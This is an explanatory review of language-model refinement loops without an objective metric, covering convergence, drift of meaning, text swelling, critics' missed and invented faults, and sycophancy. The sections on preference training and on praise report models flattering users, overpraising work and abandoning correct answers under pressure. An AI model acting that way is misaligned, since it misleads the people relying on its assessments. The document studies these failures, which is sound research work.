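# Self-critique and iterative refinement by language models without an objective metric

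## What a refinement loop is and what it lacks without a metric

In a refinement loop, a language model writes a draft, then repeatedly finds fault with it, revises it and compares the result with the previous version. People often ask for the simplest form of this. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were requests for some kind of refinement.

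Suppose a founder pastes a 500-word investor pitch into a chat window, types "improve this", and does the same with each new version, ten times in all. The tenth version is smoother than the first and probably shorter, but it may not be better. If the text were a sorting program, she could run both versions and time them. The equivalent test for a pitch is whether investors put in money, and she will learn that only once, months later, for whichever version she sent. Until then, she has only her own opinion, other people's, or a model's.

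Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this case in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. For ten of the abstracts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first revision and the tenth. Gemini picked the tenth version every time. It gave that version 5.0 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style, against 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the originals. No human reader took part. The scores are equally consistent with real improvement and with the two models favoring the same kind of polished abstract. More scores from the same judge would not distinguish between these explanations.

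The founder has no *objective metric*, a score that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Her loop still needs a *fitness function*, the score or verdict that decides which version is kept. Without a metric, that decision has to rest on judgement, which in an automated loop usually comes from another call to a model.

### The parts of a loop

A full loop has six parts. One model can fill all the roles that need a model, in separate calls with different instructions.

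| Part | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the first draft and the revisions | The task, the current draft and the critique; often all earlier rounds too |
| Critic | Looks for faults in one draft | The draft; sometimes the task, or the whole drafting conversation |
| Synthesis | Merges versions into a new one | Two or more versions and the task |
| Judge | Scores versions or ranks them | The versions, and any criteria |
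| Acceptance rule | Decides whether a new version replaces the *incumbent*, the best so far | The judge's verdict or a measured score |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | A count of rounds, the size of the last change, or a verdict |

The founder's loop has an author and a limit of ten rounds, but no acceptance rule, so each new draft replaces the last even if it is worse. This can be seen in a small example from Self-Refine, an early loop described below. The model was asked to improve an acronym over four rounds, and it scored its attempts at 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. A loop that stopped after round three and kept the latest version would have returned TACCSF, which scored 12, instead of TACC-SIM, which scored 17. Autoreason, a loop in the form of a tournament, has an acceptance rule designed around this problem.

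Stopping rules have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues suggest ending the loop when two consecutive rounds each change the text by less than 2%, measured by edit distance, and its length by less than 3%. This rule is sensible and easy to compute, but it only detects that the text has stopped changing, which can happen while the draft is still mediocre.

Designers choose how much the critic sees, and this choice has large consequences. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared critics given the full drafting conversation, that conversation plus an earlier review, only the original request and the finished work, or only the finished work. The last setup is called *context isolation*.

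### Four background terms

The *context window* is the text a model can use when it writes its next word, including instructions, earlier messages and its own previous answers. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Song puts a typical drafting session at more than 50,000 tokens and the finished work at about 5,000. A critic in the same session therefore reads the draft along with ten times as much material about how it was written, including the arguments for every choice in the draft.

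Most chat models go through *training on human preferences* after they learn to predict text. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Any bias in the comparisons can carry over to the chat model. If raters slightly favour agreement, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and optimising against it can turn a slight bias into a habit. This habit is called *sycophancy*, which means giving the answer a person seems to want or a prompt seems to call for, instead of the accurate one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this process and notes that earlier evidence for it was mostly observational.

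Researchers disagree about how strong the original lean toward agreement is. Sharma and colleagues, as reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred in one widely used dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined that dataset and two others in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found a weaker lean. In all three, the preferred and rejected responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred response was somewhat more often the more agreeable one, with gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the lean also occurred where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. So the simple explanation that raters love flattery and models learned it from them looks too strong.

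Even when a refinement loop has no user with an opinion to flatter, the prompt suggests which answer is wanted. "Improve this" implies that the draft can be improved, and "find the flaws" implies that it has some. A model that tends to satisfy requests will change a sound draft, or report flaws in it, for the same reason that it praises a bad draft when its author sounds proud.

*A model used as judge* reads one or more pieces of work and returns a score or a choice, usually with a list of criteria called a rubric. The rubric can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against judges whose rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when trained with paired rubrics that played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked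 values likely to produce it, but a rubric for a business pitch might well include a similar criterion, such as "supportive tone".

The *generation-evaluation gap*, which many papers call the generation-verification gap, is the difference between how well a model can produce good work and how well it can recognise it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it for questions with a right answer. The model writes several answers and a selector picks one. The gap is positive when the pick is more likely to be correct than a single answer from the model. Suppose a single answer is correct 60% of the time and the selector's pick from five answers is correct 75% of the time. Selection then adds 15 percentage points.

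A loop that relies on its own judgement needs this gap to be positive. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a positive gap as additional signal that a model can use to improve itself; where the gap is zero, choosing between versions is no better than taking the first. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that work on self-correction has mostly assumed a positive gap, that this assumption is fragile when the verifier makes mistakes, and that in some documented cases models generate better than they verify. Both A and B also count correct answers. An essay has no correct answer, so one has to substitute something like "the version that informed readers prefer", and the size of the gap then depends on which readers are consulted.

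### Three kinds of task

Some tasks are fully checkable. Code with good tests is the standard example, because the tests pass or fail and the program runs in a measurable time. A loop on such a task can discard every change that does not raise the score, as the metric-driven loop autoresearch does.

If a memo has an 800-word limit and a fixed set of facts, a script can count the words and a comparison with the source can catch a wrong figure. Neither check shows whether the argument is convincing, so the memo can pass both in every round of a refinement loop while its argument gets steadily duller.

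Then there are matters of judgement, such as choosing a strategy or the style of an essay, about which competent readers disagree, sometimes for good reasons. The founder's pitch falls mostly in this category.

The borders between the three depend partly on how much someone has written down about what makes an answer good. Lee and colleagues brought open-ended problems, including essay questions from the California bar exam, closer to partly checkable ones by giving each a list of yes-or-no criteria, 9.9 on average. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of the criteria appropriate. A model, GPT-4.1, still decided whether each answer met them, so grading still relied on opinion, but on smaller and more tractable questions.

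Experimenters prefer checkable tasks because they can count the errors. Much of what is known about self-critique therefore comes from arithmetic, quizzes and code, and applies to essays and strategies only by analogy.

### How the method developed, 2022 to 2024

The critique-and-revise step became widely known through *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, which used it to produce training data for a less harmful assistant. A model first answered a prompt that people or another model had written to provoke a harmful reply. It was then told to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, and after that to rewrite the answer to remove them. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

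Bai and colleagues scored the results with a preference model trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell, though they warned that such scores become less reliable at high values. The first revision seemed to them to make most of the improvement. Reading samples from their largest model, they also found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. An improved draft is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it was sound.

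Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, made the loop a general method. One model M does everything. Given a task x, it produces drafts y and feedback fb as follows:

```
y(0)   = M(drafting prompt, x)
fb(t)  = M(feedback prompt, x, y(t))
y(t+1) = M(revision prompt, x, y(0), fb(0), ..., y(t), fb(t))
```

The feedback prompt contains examples of comments that name a specific phrase and propose a specific change. The revision call receives every earlier draft and comment. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. In most tasks, it returns the last draft.

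Across seven tasks and three models, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt, but the gains varied widely by task. In grade-school maths they were 0.2 points or less, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. The largest gain was in writing dialogue replies, where GPT-4 scored 25.4 with a single attempt and 74.6 with refinement. These two scores add up to 100, as they do for the other models on this task, because they are shares of a head-to-head vote in which two equally good methods would get 50 each. Refinement did lead in that vote, but the 49.2-point difference overstates the improvement if it is compared with a rise in the share of problems solved.

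It also matters that, for tasks without an automatic score, the researchers did the human judging themselves. They judged 150 examples per dataset without knowing which method had produced which text, and GPT-4 served as a further judge. In the human vote on dialogue, the judges preferred the refined reply 48% of the time and the single attempt 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. For short replies, this is decent evidence that refinement helped, at least with the models and prompts of the time.

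Huang, Chen and colleagues then questioned the source of such gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Some earlier loops had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so they never revised a right answer. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on grade-school maths. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 problems. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, apparently because being asked to review an answer pushed it towards another plausible option. The known answers had served as a perfect acceptance rule, which accounted for most of the benefit.

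Huang and colleagues also objected to the prompt used for the first draft. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the drafting prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. Self-Refine had raised concept coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% in one attempt, and adding the self-correction step lowered it to 75.1%. Improving the first prompt is therefore worth trying before adding a loop, since it takes one model call rather than seven.

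They wrote that self-correction might still work for style and safety, because a model may be able to recognize an inappropriate reply even when it cannot spot a flaw in its own reasoning.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and came to a similar view. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself from its own prompted feedback, except on tasks that suit the method unusually well, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They also applied the complaint about weak first drafts to *Constitutional AI*, in which the model was not instructed to avoid harm in its first answer. They concluded that feedback is the bottleneck, because models revise well when the feedback is reliable but have trouble producing reliable feedback on their own work.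 Madaan and colleagues' own data support this. They checked 35 failures in code and maths by hand and attributed 94% to bad feedback and 6% to bad revision.

### What newer models change

Those results came from models that are now several generations old, and the claim that models "cannot self-correct" no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Pooled across models, a second pass helped on every benchmark. It helped most on logic puzzles with easily verified solutions, where it removed about two-thirds of the errors and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that figure reached 13%. Within one mixed benchmark, sub-tasks that models rated as easier to check tended to gain more (a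 correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing.

*RefineBench* comes closer to the founder's problem, though about a third of its questions are mathematical and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro met every criterion on 29.5% of problems at the first attempt and on 31.3% after four rounds of revising without guidance. It reached 75.8% in the same number of rounds when Lee and colleagues showed it the criteria without advice on how to meet them, and 94.7% when they told it which criteria it had failed.

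## Asking a model to improve its own draft

Four rounds of unguided revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RefineBench by less than two points. The score shows little about how those rounds changed the text, and outside a benchmark there is no score. Over repeated revisions, the model can make fewer changes until it returns the text unchanged. The text can also drift in meaning or become longer or shorter. Drift is hardest to notice when the model is also making fewer changes each round.

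### Settling down

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 would ever stop revising their 50 abstracts. They measured each revision by its *normalised edit distance*. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 (no change) and 1 (everything changed):

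```
Δ(t) = EditDistance(V(t), V(t+1)) / max(|V(t)|, |V(t+1)|, 1)
```

V(0) is the original abstract, so Δ(0) is the size of the first revision. Averaged over the abstracts, the sizes followed a simple curve closely (R² = 0.990):

```
Δ(t) ≈ A·exp(-kt) + c,   with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923, c = 0.0070
```

The first term shrinks to about 40% of its value with each round. The constant c is a floor, a small amount of fiddling that never goes away. For an abstract of 1,400 characters, the curve gives these values:

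| Revision | t | Δ(t) | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.0655 | 92 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.0302 | 42 |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.0162 | 23 |
| 4th | 3 | 0.0107 | 15 |
| 10th | 9 | 0.0070 | 10 |

On this average curve, the third and fourth revisions are the first two in a row below the stopping rule's 2% limit (Δ < 0.02), so the loop would stop after the fourth if the length had also held steady.

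These values come from runs at the default temperature. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, GPT-5.5 reached a version of every abstract that it then returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts went unchanged from the previous round at least once, but only 56% went unchanged in the tenth round. More than a third of the abstracts therefore went unchanged in one round and were revised again later.

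Some of this stability probably comes from the prompt, which instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, method, result and number, add nothing, leave good sentences alone and avoid swapping in synonyms. A simple request to "improve this" sets none of those limits.

The evidence that the settled versions were better is also weaker than it looks. The ten trajectories that Gemini judged all came from the temperature 0 runs, where the text usually stopped changing after two or three rounds, so the tenth version was usually identical to the third or fourth. Gemini still scored conciseness at 4.2 for the first revision and 5.0 for the last, a large increase for so little editing.

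Repeated revision can also alternate between similar versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 paraphrase sentences 15 times. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" and a "protection" against "overpowering the minority". They measured this similarity as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. The score was 0.81 for GPT-4o's paraphrasing and 0.86 for repeated polishing of paragraphs.

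A text that did not change between rounds would score 1 on this measure, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. The stronger evidence is that even-numbered versions resembled each other more than they resembled their odd-numbered neighbours. Switching prompts or models between rounds did not break the pattern. Wu and colleagues saw no lasting oscillation with GPT-5.5 and their stricter prompt. When a cycle does occur and its two forms differ by more than 2%, the edit-size rule never ends the loop, even though the text is only alternating between those forms.

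### People and models revising the same judgement

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested whether a second look brings a model closer to a right answer, which none of the above shows. They gave people and models the same tasks in two passes. In the first pass, each gave an answer. In the second, each saw the task again with an earlier answer and could keep or change it, with no new information. One task was to read a film review and guess its rating, from 1 to 10. There were 908 reviews, and the people were crowdworkers without special expertise.

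The researchers expressed the effect of a revision as *information gain*, in bits. For multiple-choice questions, they ran a model ten times per pass and took the share of runs that gave the correct answer. The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the second share divided by the first. If the correct answer appears in five runs out of ten before revision and eight after, the gain is log2(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. Ratings need a measure that gives credit for near misses, so there the gain depends on the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the guesses and the true ratings:

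```
gain = ½ · log2(error in first pass / error in second pass)
```

Tao and colleagues state that the formula adds no evidence beyond the accuracy and error figures. It puts both kinds of task on one scale, where a negative number means that revision made the answers less accurate. The last column below shows the results for the film ratings.

| Who revised | Error, first pass | Error, second pass | Change in error | Information gain (bits) |
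|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | +5% | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | +8% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | +11% | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | +15% | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | +29% | −0.18 |
| People, average | 2.431 | 1.997 | −18% | +0.14 |
| Three best people | 1.602 | 1.205 | −25% | +0.21 |

All five models got worse when they revised, while the people got better. The average person started with more error and so had more room to improve. Even after revising, people were on average no better than most models had been at the start. But the three best annotators started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, and still cut their error by a quarter.

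Seeing an earlier answer increased the models' error, and a control rules out the possibility that they were just erratic. When they rated the reviews again without seeing an earlier answer, their error stayed about the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error averaged 1.592 on these fresh attempts and 2.048 when it revised.

Some of the damage came from the wording of the request. The prompt told the model to agree or disagree with a rating and presented that rating as another annotator's. Tao and colleagues then tried a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error. The models revised far less often, and the harm shrank but did not disappear. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone building a refinement loop, since it requires changing only one sentence in the prompt.

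The models also had trouble telling which film ratings needed changing. On a multiple-choice maths task, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model, but they changed bad film ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as good ones. Even on the maths task, where they were better at choosing which answers to change, accuracy barely moved.

The five models are old, but an appendix repeats the maths task with two newer ones. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These small losses contrast with the gains that Stav and colleagues found when recent models made a second pass on other benchmarks. The appendix does not cover film ratings, so it is unclear whether the large losses in the table carry over to current models.

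A film rating is a matter of judgement with a known answer, so the experiment can show whether a model gets closer to the truth when it reconsiders an opinion. That bears directly on a model asked to reconsider its view of a draft. But a rating is one number, and revising it means replacing it, while an editor can fix one clumsy sentence in an essay and leave the rest alone. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a revised paragraph reads better, and it gives no reason to expect a 29% loss of quality in prose.

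### Drift of meaning

Small edits can add up to a large change even when each looks harmless. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make hostile or muddled online arguments fit for discussion. They rewarded edits that passed three automatic tests, which required an edit to keep the sentence's meaning, leave it at least as fluent, and resemble the edits people make. They set the meaning test so that 99% of the edits in a large collection of human revisions would pass. They then ran the model on its own output for 11 rounds, starting from 225 arguments.

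| | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that passed all three tests | 1,221 | 475 | 325 |
| Share of edits that kept the sentence's meaning | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Share of edits that kept the sentence fluent | 0.757 | 0.550 | 0.453 |
| Similarity of the argument to the original | 0.742 | 0.568 | 0.499 |
| Share of arguments classified as appropriate | 0.422 | 0.613 | 0.662 |

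The arguments kept moving further from the original versions, even though the number of edits fell by almost three-quarters and most of the remaining edits still passed the test for meaning. The last round lowered the similarity score by only 0.013, but the ten rounds after the first lowered it by 0.243 in total. Someone who tracked only the number of edits would have wrongly concluded that the text was settling.

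Three native English speakers compared versions of 100 arguments from four systems, and ranked the version from round 11 first 82% of the time, against 9% for the version from round 1. Readers can therefore prefer a revision even when it has drifted from the original. However, these readers were hired to judge overall quality, and the opinions in the arguments were not their own. Losing some of the original may be the goal when the text is an abusive comment, but the founder would be less pleased if her revised pitch described a slightly different company.

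One pass can be enough to cause this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. To compare the revisions, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay lay.

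Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students' own revisions usually changed any part of speech by less than 5%. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new claim contradicts.

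The expert's comments often asked for changes of content, so a model told to fix only the grammar received conflicting instructions. This makes the comparison a little unfair to the models. The conflict might explain some of the larger rewrites, but it hardly explains the reversed sentence.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a study in which people wrote an essay with or without a model's help. Those who relied heavily on the model found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. An author's satisfaction is therefore an unreliable way to detect drift.

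Unchecked drift can change a text's basic facts over much longer chains. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten trips through Thai, the fine went to a bus. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there was an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage, and tighter prompts and a lower temperature slowed the loss. The experiment is relevant to repeated revision because each trip started from the previous version, so no later step could recover a fact that an earlier one had lost.

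Larger models make such errors too. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured them without a reference answer. They gave a model a real document and an instruction that could be undone, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. They then asked the model, in a separate call, to restore the original, so any difference from it was an error. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%.

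These were the strongest models of early 2026, and each task rearranged the whole document, which is harder than polishing. A founder who asks for smoother prose should expect smaller losses. The errors would probably still be sparse but severe, as they were here, in a document that looks intact. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

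### Swelling and shrinking

Text also gets longer when each round of revision adds something and none removes anything. The clearest measurements of this come from programming. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, on 36 problems. Each problem had three to eight stages, and at every stage the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new specification. The agent saw neither the tests nor any code-quality score.

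Orlanski and colleagues tracked two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function gets a weight, which they call its mass:

```
mass(f) = CC(f) · √(lines in f)
erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
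```

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the function. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper would have been enough. Some writers have a similar habit of answering every comment on a report by adding another paragraph.

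The two measures are shares rather than totals because code has to grow as it gains features. The researchers also compared the agents' code with the histories of 473 human-written projects. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. It grew by 0.0144 per stage in the agents' code, against a human median of 0.0022 per sampled commit. A benchmark stage may well involve more new work than a typical commit, so the difference in growth rate is less certain than the difference in average verbosity.

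A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid made the code better at the start, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the code usually went on decaying at about the same rate. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. The prompt also lowered the share of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

A, text can also shrink suddenly, in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on how to do its tasks and rewrote all the notes after each task. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes at all. This is a single case, and the text was a set of working notes, but because accuracy was being measured,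 the harm was clear at once. If a model cut an essay this way, with no metric to check the result, readers could mistake the loss for good editing.

They fixed this by storing the notes as numbered items instead of having the model rewrite the whole text. The model proposed additions and changes to particular items, and ordinary code merged those into the rest. Since the model never reproduces the untouched items, it cannot lose them by accident.

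### Why a stable text need not be a better one

These results look inconsistent at first. GPT-5.5's abstracts soon stopped changing much, and Gemini judged them favorably. The film ratings got worse when the model reviewed them. The arguments moved further from the original drafts, but readers preferred the revised versions.

They are compatible because a stable text isn't necessarily a good one. When a text stops changing, that shows only that this model, given this prompt, leaves it alone. A bland pitch can be stable, and so can a pitch with a wrong figure, if the model has no reason to change the figure.

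Models also seem to revise texts towards what they would typically write themselves. Tao and colleagues compared models' explanations on the maths task with the ones the models typically gave when starting afresh. After revision, all five models' explanations were closer to these typical ones, while people's were not. The essays on self-driving cars similarly moved in a shared direction.

Whether that pull helps depends on how close the model's habits are to what the reader wants. They may be very close for machine-learning conference abstracts, because the genre is uniform and the prompt protected the facts. Readers of hostile comments want calmer wording. With film ratings, revision made the models' guesses less accurate. The guesses may have drifted towards a default range, though Tao and colleagues do not rule out other causes, such as anchoring on the earlier answer. Revision could do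 the most harm to a pitch or essay that depends on an unusual argument, because the model is most likely to smooth away the unusual part.

### What to log at each pass

A refinement loop can catch most of these faults early by recording the size of each edit, the length of the text and any claims that have gone missing.

| What to log | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance from the previous version | Stays high round after round | Rewriting for its own sake, or a cycle |
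| Edit distance from the version two back | Much smaller than the distance from the previous version | A two-step cycle |
| Edit distance from the original | Keeps rising while each single edit is small | Drift |
| Word count, in total and by section | Steady growth, or a sudden drop | Swelling, or a summary in place of a revision |
| Claims from the original | One is missing, altered or stripped of its qualification | Loss of meaning |

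It is easy to forget to compare the latest draft with the original, because the stopping rule compares only consecutive versions. Ten revisions that each change just under 2% of a text can together change almost 20% of it if they affect different parts.

Edit size also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or serious. The founder's 500-word pitch has about 3,000 characters, so a threshold of 0.02 lets up to 60 of them change unnoticed. If the pitch says that "revenue rose 40% in our two pilot cities", cutting the last five words removes 24 characters, including the space before them, for an edit distance of 0.008. The sentence is tighter, but it now describes growth across the whole company. Deleting the word "not" elsewhere could reverse a sentence's meaning with an even smaller edit distance.

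For this reason, the founder lists each claim in the original, with its figures, names and qualifications, before the first round. After every round, a script can check the figures and names, and a person or a separate model call can mark each claim as kept, changed or missing. Asking about one claim at a time is better than asking whether two versions mean the same thing. Laban and colleagues broke each document into parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compared them one by one. General similarity scores, including a verdict from GPT-5.4, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the resulting measure.

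If a claim is missing, the founder can restore it by hand or go back to the previous version. She can also ask for a list of separate edits instead of a full rewrite and accept only the ones she wants. This protects the text from a sudden collapse like the one in the agent's notes. The text can still drift slowly, as happened with Ziegenbein and colleagues' model, which also made separate edits, so she still has to compare each version with the first.

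## Asking a model to criticise: missed faults and invented faults

The founder can ask the model for a list of faults in her pitch instead of a rewrite, and decide for herself which ones to fix. The model may miss a real fault, such as a sales forecast larger than the whole market, or report one that isn't there. Her wording affects which error is more likely, since "I'm really pleased with this, any thoughts?" invites praise and "find the flaws" invites complaints.

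Three numbers describe these errors:

```
recall               = faulty drafts rejected / all faulty drafts
false-rejection rate = sound drafts rejected  / all sound drafts
precision            = faulty drafts rejected / all drafts rejected
```

A critic that rejects every draft has perfect recall but also a 100% false-rejection rate, so neither number means much alone. Precision is the chance that a given rejection is right, which is what someone reading the rejection wants to know. It depends on both the critic and the share of drafts that are faulty.

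### Missed faults

Models miss most of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of the errors. Three others, which ran on a much larger model, found between 15% and 21%. The best system had noted some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of the final review.

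A more pointed prompt can raise recall. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models looked for 145 known errors in manuscripts. They found 12.1% of them with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that stressed verification, which still left more than three-quarters undetected.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, which show up clearly only on sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore had systems review clean copies of papers, and a panel judged which of their complaints were clearly false. For most systems, fewer than one complaint in ten was. On astrophysics papers, a more structured prompt lowered the share of false complaints from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but raised it from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. On machine-learning papers, it raised the share for every provider.

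Some of that rise comes from the way the share is calculated. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false complaints out of 131 with the simpler prompt and 9 out of 69 with the structured one. The share of false complaints rose from 9% to 13% even though their number fell, because the structured prompt removed many general remarks that were rarely wrong. The founder would probably prefer the second list, which is shorter and contains fewer false complaints.

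### Praise and retreat

*Feedback sycophancy* is praise based on what the writer seems to hope for instead of the quality of the work. Sharma and colleagues documented it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they found that many chatbots gave more positive feedback on things the user was invested in, and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. This summary is part of a discussion of Guinzburg, a writer who showed her work to ChatGPT. ChatGPT called her writing "clear" and "intimate", which would fit almost any decent personal essay, and praised lines she had not written.

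Newer models still overpraise, mainly where quality is a matter of interpretation. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to users' moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of its responses on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. The rate on moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The praise was mostly for the user's answer, not their intelligence or effort, so it can easily be mistaken for an assessment. A pitch has no answer key, so in this respect it is probably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry.

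Preference training explains only part of this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it.

The phrasing of a question can change a model's answer more than the user would expect. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the models, by 27 percentage points on average. Newer models tended to agree less often with "right?" than with a neutral question. But stating a preference without "right?", as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", raised agreement in 105 of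 the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

These were choices between two defensible options, and none involved a draft, but they suggest that a model that disagrees when asked "this pitch is ready, right?" may not be a stern critic in general. The founder should leave her own opinion, including any doubts, out of the request.

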